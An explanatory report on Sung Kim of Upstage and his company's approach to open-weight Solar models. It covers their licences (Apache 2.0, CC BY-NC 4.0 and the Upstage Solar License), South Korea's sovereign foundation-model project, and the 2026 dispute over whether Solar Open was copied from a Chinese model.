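# Sung Kim's views on open-weight models and model licensing

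## Sung Kim, Upstage and what a model licence controls

Sung Kim (Kim Sung-hoon, known online as hunkim) is a South Korean computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Upstage, which makes the Solar language models. Upstage has released several Solar models for anyone to download, under quite different licences, and also sells access to Solar models. Since 2025 it has also built models with support from the South Korean government, which wants domestic models that other Korean companies can use. Kim's position on openness therefore involves revenue and national policy as much as research.

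Kim has spent much of his career on software and teaching for the general public. As a student at Daegu University, he built Kkachine, Korea's first automated search engine according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Sung Kim*. In 1995 he co-founded Nara Vision, where, as chief technology officer, he worked on KkebiMail, one of the country's first webmail services. He earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on using machine learning to predict software bugs, and has been a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) since 2009, though he is now on leave. From 2017 to 2020 he was the founding head of Clova AI, the AI arm of the Korean internet company Naver. He also made "Deep Learning for Everyone", a free online course. The course is weak evidence of his views on open models, because publishing a company's best model may give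 rivals a product, which free lectures do not.

Kim started Upstage in 2020 with Lee Hwalseok, the chief technology officer, and Park Eunjeong, the chief strategy officer. Asia Economy notes that both colleagues also came from Naver. The company sells document-processing software and language models to businesses. Some customers send requests to a Solar model over the internet, and others run one on their own machines, according to the company description in Amazon (2024), which announced that Solar was available on Amazon's cloud service.

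### What a company publishes when it publishes weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. Upstage's SOLAR 10.7B, released in December 2023, has 10.7 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), and the developer cannot switch that copy off. With an API, the user sends text to a model on the developer's servers and receives text back. The developer keeps the weights and can change the price or withdraw the model.

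Developers can publish weights at more than one stage of training. A base model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Further training on examples of requests and answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that works as a chatbot. A company can publish either or both, and can license each differently.

Developers who release a model's weights usually keep the training data and training code private. An outsider who has only the weights can alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it, and can learn little for certain about the text used to train it. According to the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 업스테이지 '솔라 오픈 2' 출격…독파모 2라운드 승부수*, Upstage published a technical report on the architecture and training methods alongside the weights of Solar Open 2, its July 2026 model. Such a report helps somewhat, but describing a method falls short of providing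 the materials needed to repeat it.

This gap separates an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, from open-source AI in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system. The Korean policy researcher 권 (2026) explains in *글로벌 AI 경쟁력 확보를 위한 오픈소스AI 활성화 방안* that the initiative's AI definition has separate categories for whole open-source AI systems, open-source models and open weights. The Linux Foundation has its own framework for grading releases by how much of the development process an outsider could reproduce.

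Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. 권 analysed 964 notable models from 1950 to June 2025 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Developers had disclosed information about the training data for 458 of them, though not necessarily the data itself. They had given access to 269 of the models and to the training code for 237. 권 also surveyed 371 AI developers in Korea, who said an open release should chiefly include training data and information about it as well as the model.

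Everyday Korean usage is looser than these definitions. In one article, 이 calls Solar Open 2 an open-weight model and also describes its release as part of a government policy of publishing models as "open source". When Kim or a Korean official speaks of open source, it is safer to assume they mean downloadable weights unless they also mention data and code.

### One company, two licences

A model's licence sets out what people may do with the model after they download it. For example, if a small firm in Seoul downloads a model and fine-tunes it on insurance contracts, the licence determines whether the firm may sell the result to insurers.

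If the model carries Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that software developers have used for two decades, the firm can go ahead without the developer's approval and without paying a fee. The iNews24 reporter 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, explains that Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, including further training on a company's own data and building the result into a product. If the firm gives the model to customers, it must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and say which files it changed. It does not have to publish its fine-tuned weights, so it can keep them private even when it sells a product built on them.

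Under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, the same firm can download the model, fine-tune it as an experiment and share the result for free, provided it credits the developer. The licence prohibits uses aimed primarily at commercial advantage or payment, so the firm cannot sell the result or charge insurers for access to it on the firm's own server. To do either, it would need separate permission from the developer, who could charge for it.

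Upstage has used both licences, and in 2026 it moved to its own, the Upstage Solar License, which allows commercial use but adds naming and credit requirements. Other developers restrict where their models can be used. In December 2026 the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, checked the licences of open-weight models from Chinese companies including Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax and found that some excluded South Korea from the territory they cover. A Korean engineer can presumably still obtain the files, but a Korean company that builds a product on them takes a legal risk. This is a problem for South Korea because its developers rely heavily on Chinese models. It also strengthens the case for domestic models with dependable terms, which the government began to fund in 2025.

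### The Independent AI Foundation Model Project

The Ministry of Science and ICT and three public agencies opened the competition in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others can build applications. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the purpose was to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on global AI models. Korean officials call this goal sovereign AI. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the leading models from the previous six months, according to the call for applicants as reported in Asia Economy's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*.

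Fifteen consortia applied to a programme with a first-year budget of 200 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Asia Economy's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* describes the support. For 2025 Upstage was to receive either 512 Nvidia B200 processors or 1,024 older H100s. Each team got 2.8 billion won to build its own training data and a share in data the ministry bought for all five. Only Upstage asked for help recruiting researchers from abroad, and the government agreed to cover their salaries and research costs.

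The money let Upstage attempt larger models. Its vice president Kwon Sunil said in Asia Economy's *Upstage Aims for 'AI Technology Leadership' with New 300B-Parameter Solar Model* that the company had previously limited its models to sizes that would earn a return from business customers. The project allowed it to aim for the highest performance it could reach, starting at 100 billion parameters and growing to 300 billion. Kwon also spoke of working "from a public interest perspective, beyond commercialization and productization". This is a colleague's account of the company's motives, and Kim may not describe them the same way.

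Teams must pass an evaluation roughly every six months to stay in the project. In the January 2026 round, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user feedback. It had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Naver had used existing open-source components, with their trained weights intact, to process video and audio. The vice minister, Ryu Jemyung, accepted that there was no licensing problem, but the project required teams to train from scratch, meaning from randomly initialised weights. Naver had not done so, so the ministry did not consider its model independent.

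The ministry then recruited a replacement, Motif Technologies, and four teams entered the second round. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG passed it in August 2026. The plan in January had been to narrow the field to two by the end of the year, but Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported in August that the ministry was reconsidering the project's structure.

### How far the ministry obliges teams to publish

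If the ministry required Upstage to publish its 2026 models, those releases are weak evidence of what Kim would have done otherwise. Upstage appears to have been under strong pressure to publish but to have had considerable freedom over the terms.

The original call described the future models as "open source-oriented", according to Asia Economy, and the government's share of the costs depended partly on how much a team opened, which implies that teams could choose how open to be. When the ministry announced the five winners, it credited them with proposing policies that would let other companies use their models commercially, Asia Economy reported. This suggests that the rules did not already require such policies. Later descriptions are firmer. By July 2026, 이 wrote that the ministry's stated policy was to release the project's models fully as open source, and presented the publication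 of Solar Open 2's weights as part of that policy.

The teams' actions are more informative than the wording. 서 compared the four second-round models and found that every team had posted its weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but that their licences varied widely. SK Telecom had used Apache 2.0 since the first round, and LG switched to it from its own licence. Upstage used the Upstage Solar License. Motif allowed only personal, educational and non-commercial research use, and required prior written permission for commercial use. Those terms would be hard to reconcile with a rule that every model be open to commercial use. Motif was eliminated in that round, but the evaluation covered benchmarks, expert opinion and a public trial, so its elimination is weak evidence of a hidden licensing requirement.

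The ministry did set a minimum for training data. Teams must release at least 50% of the data they obtain with government funds, according to Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026). LG released a selection that met the minimum, while Upstage and three others released everything that passed the quality checks. Upstage released 1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text for training base models and 500,000 records for later training. Access is free to anyone in South Korea. Upstage therefore released more than required, but taxpayers had funded the collection, so the company gave up less than if it had released data it had paid for itself.

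An August 2026 notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT, however, shows that the ministry expects the teams to earn money from their models. The notice, *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(2차) 공고문* (2026), invites suppliers to provide lecture recordings as shared training data. It requires that the teams be free to make commercial use of any model they train on the recordings. It doesn't mention publishing weights, but that proves little because the notice binds data suppliers.

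None of these documents contains a clause requiring a team to publish its weights or use a particular licence, though the agreements between the ministry and the teams may. The most reasonable reading for now is that a team hoping to keep its place and its subsidy had little practical choice about publishing, but the licence was largely its own decision. The terms Upstage attached to its 2026 models are therefore better evidence of its preferences than their release. SOLAR 10.7B is better evidence still, since it came out a year and a half before the project existed. According to 권, Upstage releases models openly to prove its technical ability and so become better known abroad, a motive that does not depend on the project either.

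### Upstage's main models, 2023 to 2026

Upstage developed a commercial line called Solar Pro after SOLAR 10.7B and before the government-backed Solar Open models. Amazon dates a preview to September 2024 and the full 22-billion-parameter model to December. The preview's weights were probably public, since it led models under 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models. Solar Pro 2 was out by 24 July 2025, when Asia Economy called it a recent release. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

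| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights public | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B, base model | December 2023 | 10.7 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, instruction-tuned | December 2023 | 10.7 billion | Yes | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Solar Pro Preview | September 2024 | 22 billion | Probably | — |
| Solar Pro | December 2024 | 22 billion | — | — |
| Solar Pro 2 | By July 2025 | — | — | — |
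| Solar Pro 3 | After Solar Pro 2 | — | — | — |
| Solar Open 100B | January 2026 | About 100 billion | Yes | Upstage Solar License |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 250 billion, 15 billion active at a time | Yes | Upstage Solar License |

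## SOLAR 10.7B in 2023: a permissive base model and a non-commercial chat model

Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B from Mistral 7B, whose weights the French company Mistral AI had released under Apache 2.0 in September 2023. Upstage enlarged the model, trained it further and published the result in December.

### How Upstage enlarged Mistral 7B

Upstage's researchers call their method depth up-scaling. They describe it in *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), a paper with 18 authors, the last of whom is Kim (as Sunghun Kim). A model like Mistral 7B is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom as lists of numbers, and each layer transforms the output of the layer below. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, which the researchers turned into 48:

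1. They loaded Mistral's weights into a 32-layer model and made a second copy of it.
2. They removed the last 8 layers from the first copy, leaving layers 1 to 24, and the first 8 from the second copy, leaving layers 9 to 32.
3. They placed the second copy on top of the first, which gave 24 + 24 = 48 layers.
4. They continued training the whole model on more text.

If a developer makes two copies of a model with n layers, removes m layers from each and joins them, the new model has 2(n − m) layers. For SOLAR 10.7B, that is 2 × (32 − 8) = 48. The 16 extra layers increase the parameter count from about 7.2 billion to 10.7 billion.

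Stacking two complete copies would have been simpler, but the output of layer 32 would then have fed into a copy of layer 1, which was trained to handle unprocessed text. With the cut, layer 24 feeds layer 9, which is a smaller mismatch. The joined model still performs worse than the original at first, but further training fixes this. Both theory and hardware limits influenced the choice of eight layers.

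The method was easy to copy. *XMainframe* (2024), a project on modernising old business software, applied it to DeepSeek-Coder 7B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It removed 6 of the 30 layers from each copy, which again gave a 48-layer model, this time with 10.5 billion parameters.

Lee reported in *Korean LLM Solar tops ranking of best open source models* that SOLAR took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with 74.2 points, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lee also wrote that this was the first time Upstage had been recognised on the leaderboard for its own technology. That description was generous, because SOLAR started from Mistral's weights and so does not meet the from-scratch standard Kim defended in 2026.

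The 74.2 was the instruction-tuned model's average over six tests. The base model scored 66.04, about five points above Mistral 7B and slightly below Meta's much larger Llama 2 70B. Upstage checked four of the six tests for questions that had leaked into the training data and reported no contamination. It had not yet checked the other two.

### Why the chat model was non-commercial

Upstage released the base model under Apache 2.0 and the instruction-tuned chat model under CC BY-NC 4.0, so companies could build products on the base model but not on the chat model, which had topped the leaderboard. However, Upstage warned in *Meet 10.7B Solar*, its description page on Hugging Face, that the base model could only generate "random text" until someone fine-tuned it for chat.

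Upstage's stated reason, on the same page, was that it had fine-tuned the chat model partly on non-commercial data such as Alpaca. Alpaca is a collection of 52,000 instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model and released for non-commercial use. Upstage's page for the chat model, *SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0*, lists training data that includes a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, several other public datasets, and mathematics examples that Upstage generated.

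On this account the restriction came with the data, so it is not evidence that Kim wanted to reserve commercial use for Upstage. The timing gives this some support. The base model's change log (Upstage, *SOLAR-10.7B-v1.0*, 2023) shows that staff uploaded the files on 12 December and added a licence section on 14 December. On 13 December an independent developer, TheBloke, posted a converted copy of the chat model (*SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0-GGUF*, 2023) with an Apache 2.0 label. A user, pepperscene, later remarked that Upstage had changed the licence after an original Apache release (*License*). Upstage probably first released both models under Apache 2.0, then noticed the terms on its fine-tuning data and corrected the chat model's licence. TheBloke's label doesn't prove this, since it could have been a mistake.

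However, Upstage chose the data and could have tuned the chat model on something else. It also knew that a non-commercial licence could bring in customers. In the discussion *License and commercial use*, a user named Bauzer asked about the same restriction on an earlier Upstage model built on Llama 2. The reply directed commercial users to Upstage's sales page for private language models, and Kim's account, hunkim, closed the discussion. Perhaps Upstage meant to sell those users a version tuned on other data, which would be consistent with the explanation it later gave for SOLAR.

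Upstage answered differently for SOLAR when rjmehta asked, in the discussion *Change licence type to commercial friendly*, whether it planned to release the chat model under a licence that allowed commercial use. It pointed to the Apache-licensed base model and added, "we hope our community will create instruction finetuning with commercially viable datasets." The hunkim account closed this discussion too, so Kim probably saw the reply and may have written it, but it is safer to attribute it to Upstage. The reply offered a free way to build a commercial product and did not mention the company's paid services, which would be surprising if Upstage planned to use the licence to protect sales.

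Outside developers built on the base model. In January 2024 the Korean developer Junbum Lee released a version with a larger Korean vocabulary and further training on public Korean text, also under Apache 2.0, according to Featherless AI's *OPEN SOLAR KO 10.7B* (2024). In *about data*, Lotte Innovate, the technology arm of a Korean conglomerate, told timelogger that it had tuned its own version of SOLAR on two public datasets, one of them translated.

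The restriction still limited developers who built on the chat model. The German company VAGO Solutions told pepperscene that it normally tried to publish its models for commercial use but had to respect Upstage's terms. The chip maker Nvidia offered the chat model on its own servers for a time and also marked it for non-commercial use only in *solar-10.7b-instruct*.

### What Upstage did not disclose

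The Alpaca problem raised the question of whether Upstage had also used restricted data in the base model. On the Hugging Face page for *SOLAR 10.7B*, a developer asked what text the company had used for the continued training, and whether OpenAI's models or a source with similar terms had generated any of it. Someone replied that Upstage could not share details of its training techniques and datasets because of "the high level of competition in this field", though it had listed the fine-tuning datasets. The reply was probably Kim's, since the developer then thanked hunkim by name.

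This is the clearest sign from 2023 of what Kim was willing to share. Upstage would give competitors the finished base model and a paper on how it had enlarged Mistral 7B, but not the training data or the details of its training methods. The developer concluded that commercial use under Apache 2.0 must be fine and asked Upstage to say if not. Upstage again refused to share the information and did not answer the question about OpenAI's terms. A cautious company would therefore have had to take Upstage's word that the chat model's restrictions did not apply to the base model.

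The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council that grades how open AI models are, criticises SOLAR on similar grounds. Its *Solar* (2026) reports no training code or datasheet for the model, and only partial information on the model's page. It also notes that Mistral had disclosed nothing about the training data for Mistral 7B. SOLAR therefore depends on two sets of undisclosed training data, Mistral's and Upstage's, and Upstage could not have published Mistral's.

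Some of the Index's other entries are unreliable. It lists the base model under Meta's community licence, but Upstage's page lists it under Apache 2.0, which is also the licence of Mistral 7B, the model the Index says SOLAR was built on. The Index lists no specific fine-tuning datasets, although Upstage names them. Both entries would fit Upstage's earlier Llama 2 model better, and the compilers may have carried them over from it. The criticism about training data and code does not depend on these entries, and Upstage's refusal to give details supports it.

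### The case for open models as a small company's route

Upstage's staff argued in 2023 that open models let a small company compete with much larger ones. Haley (2023), a member of its communications team, made this argument most fully in *ECOSYSTEM OF OPEN SOURCE LLM AND KOREAN MODEL*. Haley wrote that fine-tuning an open model spares a company the expense of gathering huge amounts of data and building its own system, so organisations with little capital can develop new models and services. Haley acknowledged concerns about misuse but thought the effect on the industry was positive, and offered Upstage as the example.

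The example is fair. In June 2023 Upstage set up an eight-person team to see whether it could train a Korean language model. In a September interview published by Upstage, two of its engineers said the team had fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA and then a 70-billion-parameter model from Llama 2. The first topped the Open LLM Leaderboard in July. The second scored 72.3 soon after, just above the 71.9 for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. The leaderboard then used four tests, so these scores are not comparable with SOLAR's 74.2. Meta had paid to train the original models, and Upstage reached the top in about two months.

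Upstage's engineers openly wanted the attention that a leaderboard place would bring, and this was one reason to publish. Kim Sang-hoon, the team's technical leader (not the chief executive), called first place "an important indicator of our technical prowess". He also said that the team planned to adapt LLaMA to Korean first and eventually train a completely new Korean model, so Upstage was already treating other companies' weights as a temporary starting point.

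A third benefit is free work by outside developers, such as Junbum Lee's Korean version of SOLAR. The reply to rjmehta shows that Upstage hoped for more such work. But Upstage could not control what outsiders built. A free Korean SOLAR helped the company's reputation but was also a possible substitute for its paid Korean model.

Kim's own known remarks from 2023 to 2025 are much less specific. When SOLAR came out, he said in a statement quoted by Lee, "we hope that Upstage's Solar will become a model for everyone". In June 2024 he gave a talk at an Upstage event called "Solar: The Best Fine-Tunable LLM", which suggests that he saw adaptation by others as a selling point. The paper he co-wrote linked the Apache licence to "broad access and application", but it had 18 authors. None of these remarks discusses Llama 2 or DeepSeek, whose open models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, though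 he may well have spoken about both elsewhere. For now, the small-company argument can be attributed only to Upstage's staff, though it is reasonable to infer that Kim shared it.

### How Upstage earned money from SOLAR

If Upstage gave the base model away, it needed something else to sell. Jang (2024) reported in *Upstage releases Solar API for Free* that in February 2024 the company opened a trial API, free until 31 March, with models for conversation and translation. On 21 March, Amazon (2024) announced the commercial version, SOLAR MINI, for its cloud service, and companies could fine-tune it on their own data.

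SOLAR MINI and the chat model that anyone could download were different models, though both had 10.7 billion parameters. The downloadable model concentrated on English and single exchanges, while SOLAR MINI worked in Korean and English and had a version for longer conversations. Upstage had trained SOLAR MINI on Korean text from the 1 Trillion Token Club, an alliance it founded in 2023. According to Haley, partners who contributed more than 100 million words would share in the profits. Upstage therefore kept the Korean abilities that most Korean businesses would want, and the data behind them, for its paying customers.

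ConnectWave, an Upstage customer that runs price-comparison websites, trained a private version of SOLAR MINI on data about 1.4 billion products to handle tasks such as delivery tracking and questions about returns. Another customer, the education company Qanda, was developing a model for mathematics problems. Under Apache 2.0, either company could have downloaded the base model and done the work without paying Upstage. They worked with Upstage anyway, which suggests that they valued its Korean model or its engineers' help, neither of which came with the free weights.

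The free release also served as advertising. In its announcement, Amazon credited SOLAR MINI with a leaderboard score of 74.2, which the downloadable chat model had earned. Kim addressed business customers in the same announcement and did not mention openness: "From day one, we've designed Upstage to become a global AI player."

It is harder to tell how much business the release brought in. Qanda is weak evidence because the news service that carried Jang's report had already covered Qanda's partnership with Upstage in November 2023, a month before SOLAR came out. The earlier leaderboard wins may have helped Upstage get that partnership, but they depended on Meta's models. Neither Amazon nor Upstage gave a revenue figure for SOLAR when they announced these products.

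Upstage has kept developing small models for business. In October 2026 it announced Solar Mini 4, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time to keep costs down, according to 이 (2026) in *비용 낮추고 성능 높였다…업스테이지 '솔라 미니 4' 공개*.

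## Solar Open 100B in 2026: the copying dispute and Upstage's own licence

Upstage presented Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025, at the first showing of models from the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, and the weights were on Hugging Face by New Year. Within days the head of another Korean start-up accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, and Kim had to explain publicly what a developer may take from other companies' open models. Upstage had also written its own licence, which sets out other developers' obligations to Upstage when they build on Solar.

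### The model

Kim and 36 co-authors describe the model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The model has 102.6 billion parameters in 48 layers. Each layer contains 129 small sub-networks called experts. One processes every token, and the model picks 8 of the other 128 for each token, so it uses only about 12 billion parameters at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Upstage trained it on 19.7 trillion tokens with 480 Nvidia B200 processors.

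The researchers call open models "pivotal for democratizing access" to the technology but complain that the leading ones mainly serve English and Chinese. Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content, so Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training text, using only open models, partly to comply with licences. This avoids the kind of problem that Upstage blamed for the non-commercial licence on its 2023 chat model.

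### The accusation and the public session

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small part of each model, and found a similarity of 96.8%. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quotes Ko as calling it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project. The first elimination round was about to begin, and if Ko was right, Upstage had broken the project's from-scratch rule.

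Kim replied the next day at a session in Gangnam, Seoul. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched the livestream at its peak, according to Digital Today. He showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). KoreaTechDesk quotes him comparing these records to a "parenting diary" and adding, "it proves we raised our own model."

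The logs are good evidence because a model that starts from random weights predicts text very badly at first and improves over weeks, and Upstage's error curves had this shape. A model that started from GLM's weights would have predicted text fairly well from the first day. A company could fake a curve, but faking a matching series of checkpoints would be much harder.

Kim called the accusation false and asked for a public apology. Ko deleted the original report and apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* dates the apology to 2 January and quotes Ko as accepting that it was hard to tell from the similarity of these values whether two models shared weights. The science minister, Baek Kyunghoon, thanked both chief executives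 and praised the debate.

Ko could run the comparison only because Upstage and Zhipu had both published their models' weights. The open weights also let other researchers check the comparison within hours.

### Why a similarity of 96.8% meant little

A language model repeatedly rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them in a steady range. It then multiplies each one by a learned LayerNorm parameter. These parameters usually start at 1.0 and mostly stay positive during training.

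Ko used cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the numbers in both lists are positive and all close to the same value, the arrows will point in almost the same direction, even if the lists' finer patterns differ.

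Take a = (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and b = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1):

- The products add up to 0.90 + 1.10 + 0.99 = 2.99. Each arrow's squared length is 3.02, so the cosine similarity is 2.99 / 3.02, or about 0.99.
- Both lists have a mean of 1.0. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1).
- The same calculation on these remainders gives −0.01 / 0.02 = −0.5.

The last figure is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether two lists rise and fall together. Here they tend to move in opposite directions, although the cosine similarity is nearly perfect.

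Upstage presented a Pearson analysis at the session and reported no match. Ko's company, Sionic AI, then redid its analysis and reached the same result in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. For comparison, it added the models INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
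|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open resembled Microsoft's model more than Zhipu's by Ko's original measure. Sionic AI also compared layers in different positions, in case Upstage had copied GLM's layers and shifted them. This was worth checking because Upstage had made SOLAR 10.7B by cutting and restacking another model's layers. The correlations were near zero throughout.

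Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another. That is fair, because long retraining might erase the pattern. But the known derivative had kept the pattern almost perfectly, so the near-zero correlation is evidence against the simple copy and fine-tune Ko alleged. Together with the training records, it makes it very unlikely that the weights were copied.

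Some of Kim's other figures were weaker. He said that the parameters Ko compared made up about 0.0004% of the model. This is correct, since 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm parameters each come to 393,216 out of 102.6 billion. However, Digital Today also reports him as saying that this showed the other 99.9996% to be completely different. It did not show that, because Ko had not compared the rest. KoreaTechDesk misreported the figure, saying that 0.0004% of the parameters "matched".

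Kim's vocabulary figures are more useful. A model's tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list, and Ko's side had claimed that Upstage reused another model's list. Kim replied that Solar Open's list had 196,000 items and the other model's about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. That is 41% of Solar Open's list, while Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually share over 70%. The overlap is 53% of the smaller list, still well below 70%. Some overlap is unavoidable because any tokenizers trained on English text and code will share many common pieces.

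### What Kim thinks a developer may borrow

At the session, Kim's working definition of "from scratch" allowed a developer to take ideas from another model's architecture and follow the style of its inference code (the code that runs a finished model), but not to use another model's trained weights as they are.

Upstage borrowed openly on these terms. The *Solar Open Technical Report* compares the model's settings with those of four open-weight models, including GLM-4.5. It says Upstage stayed close to "proven designs" from GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b when choosing the number of experts. Upstage departed from GLM-4.5 elsewhere, for example by using experts in every layer. The similarity in architecture was therefore public, and it was not an offence by Kim's definition.

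The definition also doesn't cover training data. Open models, presumably including other companies' models, generated the synthetic text that made up as much as 64% of the data in the later phases of pre-training. Solar Open could therefore have learned a good deal from foreign models without containing any of their weights. Kim's standard concerns where the weights came from, which is narrower than independence from other developers.

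After deleting the report, Ko argued that Upstage appeared to have used most of GLM-4.5-Air's training code unchanged and should by custom have credited the source from the start. Kim answered that major developers of open models, Upstage included, do not publish their training code, so Upstage had no access to Zhipu's. This is the clearest statement in Kim's own name of something Upstage keeps closed, and Kim presented withholding training code as normal industry practice. The practice is common but not universal, as 권's count of notable models shows.

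The complaint about credit had some substance for the inference code, which was public. Kim denied that Upstage had taken source code and tampered with its licence, and said the company had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make Solar Open easier to run. The code's Apache 2.0 licence allows this, and Upstage had since updated the wording to cite the source accurately.

Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who passes the code on to keep its notices, so their wording matters. On Hugging Face, the user kelinliu pointed out that the header of Solar Open's main code file credited the dense version of GLM-4, although the code looked much closer to the mixture-of-experts version. Upstage staff agreed. They had prepared a corrected file but decided not to post it, because they were adding Solar Open to Hugging Face's own software library and planned to delete the old file afterwards. The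 error looks like carelessness rather than concealment, since even the inaccurate header named GLM-4 as a source.

### The Naver decision

The ministry applied much the same rule as Kim. KoreaTechDesk reported on 3 January that the ministry judged originality by whether a developer had initialised the weights randomly and kept a complete record of training. On 15 January the ministry announced that Upstage had passed the first round and Naver Cloud had not.

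Naver had used a vision encoder from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process. Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* notes that critics had found high cosine similarity and high Pearson correlation between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. Pearson correlation had helped to clear Upstage, so the same test distinguished the two cases. Naver admitted the reuse and called the encoder an "optic nerve" that merely passes signals to the model, but Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* reports that it held about 12% of the model's parameters.

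Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) partly defend Naver in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. They write that the government had been unclear about what teams could take from open-source models, and that it settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their work. The rule they describe allowed foreign architectures but required teams to initialise and train even auxiliary components themselves. Kim's definition, given before the decision, therefore matched the ministry's eventual rule. It also suited Upstage, whose model met it.

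According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry also held that any open-source technology in a team's model must be free from outside control and interference. Qwen was free to use, but industry experts worried that Alibaba might change the licence later. By this reasoning, a country is not independent if a foreign company sets the licence terms for the next version, even if the current terms are good.

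Kim has not applied the from-scratch standard to all of Upstage's work, since he co-authored the paper on SOLAR 10.7B, which was not trained from scratch. The January definition is best read as a test of what counts as an independent model in this competition. It does not imply that building on other companies' weights is wrong, and Upstage's own licence allows others to build on its weights.

### The Upstage Solar License

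The licence was not a response to Ko, since Upstage's model page, *Solar Open* (2025), already listed it as the "Solar-Apache License 2.0" before the planned release on 31 December. The name was the same in early January, and the licence covered only the weights, while the code was under ordinary Apache 2.0, according to Upstage's *Solar Open* page from that time. By 17 January the licence had become the "Upstage Solar License" on Upstage's *Solar Open* page. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, has the full text, dated 16 January.

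The earlier name suggests that Upstage had modified Apache 2.0 from the start, though the first version may have had different terms. The new text includes a statement that the licence has no connection with the Apache Software Foundation, so Upstage probably changed the name to avoid implying one.

Most of the licence's text comes from Apache 2.0, including the permission for commercial use. The copyright licence is irrevocable, so although Upstage can put different terms on its next model, it cannot take back rights to this one from people who comply. This partly answers the concern about control in the Naver case.

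The main addition, Section 4(e), applies to anyone who distributes or "makes available" an AI model built from Solar Open. That person must:

1. give the new model a name beginning with "Solar", such as "Solar-MyModel-v1";
2. prominently display "Built with Solar" in related websites, user interfaces or documentation;
3. supply a copy of the licence, with the original copyright notice and any notice file.

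The developer must not use the name to suggest that Upstage endorses the model or that it is an official Upstage product. The developer may put different terms on the new model as a whole if they still meet these duties. They do not have to publish its weights.

### What the licence means for three users

The effects below are inferences from the wording, and a court might read it differently.

An insurance company that tunes Solar Open on its own claims records for its own staff probably has no obligations under Section 4(e), because it has not distributed the model or made it available. The licence treats companies under common control as a single user, so sharing the model with a subsidiary is probably safe too. That may change if the insurer uses the model in a chatbot for its customers. Under plain Apache 2.0, the notice duties arise when someone passes on copies, which running a chatbot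 does not involve. "Make available" is broader and may well include a service that customers reach over the internet.

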